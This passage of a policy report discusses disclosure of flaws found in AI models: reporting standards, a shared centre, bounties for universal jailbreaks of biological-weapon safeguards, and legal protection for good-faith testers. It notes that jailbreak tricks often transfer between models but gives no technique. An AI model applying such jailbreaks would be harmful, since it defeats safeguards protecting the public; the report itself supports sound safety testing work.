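1. Researchers should use a standard report that identifies the model, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it.
2. Developers should accept reports on a wide range of flaws, including bias and privacy as well as security, and protect the people who send them.
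3. A shared centre should pass each report to every company that might have the same problem.

The third recommendation responds to a difference between AI and most older software. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a trick that defeats one model often works on others. The shutdown of Fable 5 after Amazon's report is another reason for an agreed procedure. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. A shorter period would suit a dangerous model, but agreeing on one beforehand might have made the shutdown unnecessary.

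#### What companies and lawmakers have granted

The broadest commitment companies have made is the safe harbour in the EU's code of practice. Several developers also pay for reports of certain flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats their protections against biological weapons. These programmes give testers permission and money, but the company chooses what they test and often who takes part. OpenAI required participants in its biology programme to sign a confidentiality agreement, which limits what the public can learn. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, published a standard promise of protection for AI researchers that any developer can adopt.

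Legislators have done less. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in 2025 to protect people who look for security weaknesses, if they cause no damage, seek no improper profit and promptly report what they find. Like the Justice Department's policy, the change protects security research and would not clearly cover a test for bias.

In the United States, researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. The office refused in 2024, reasoning that the main obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which a copyright exemption would not remove. That was probably correct, but it left the researchers without protection. Congress could protect them without delaying the release of any model. It could bar companies from suing or banning people who test released models in good faith, report serious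 flaws promptly and avoid other users' data.
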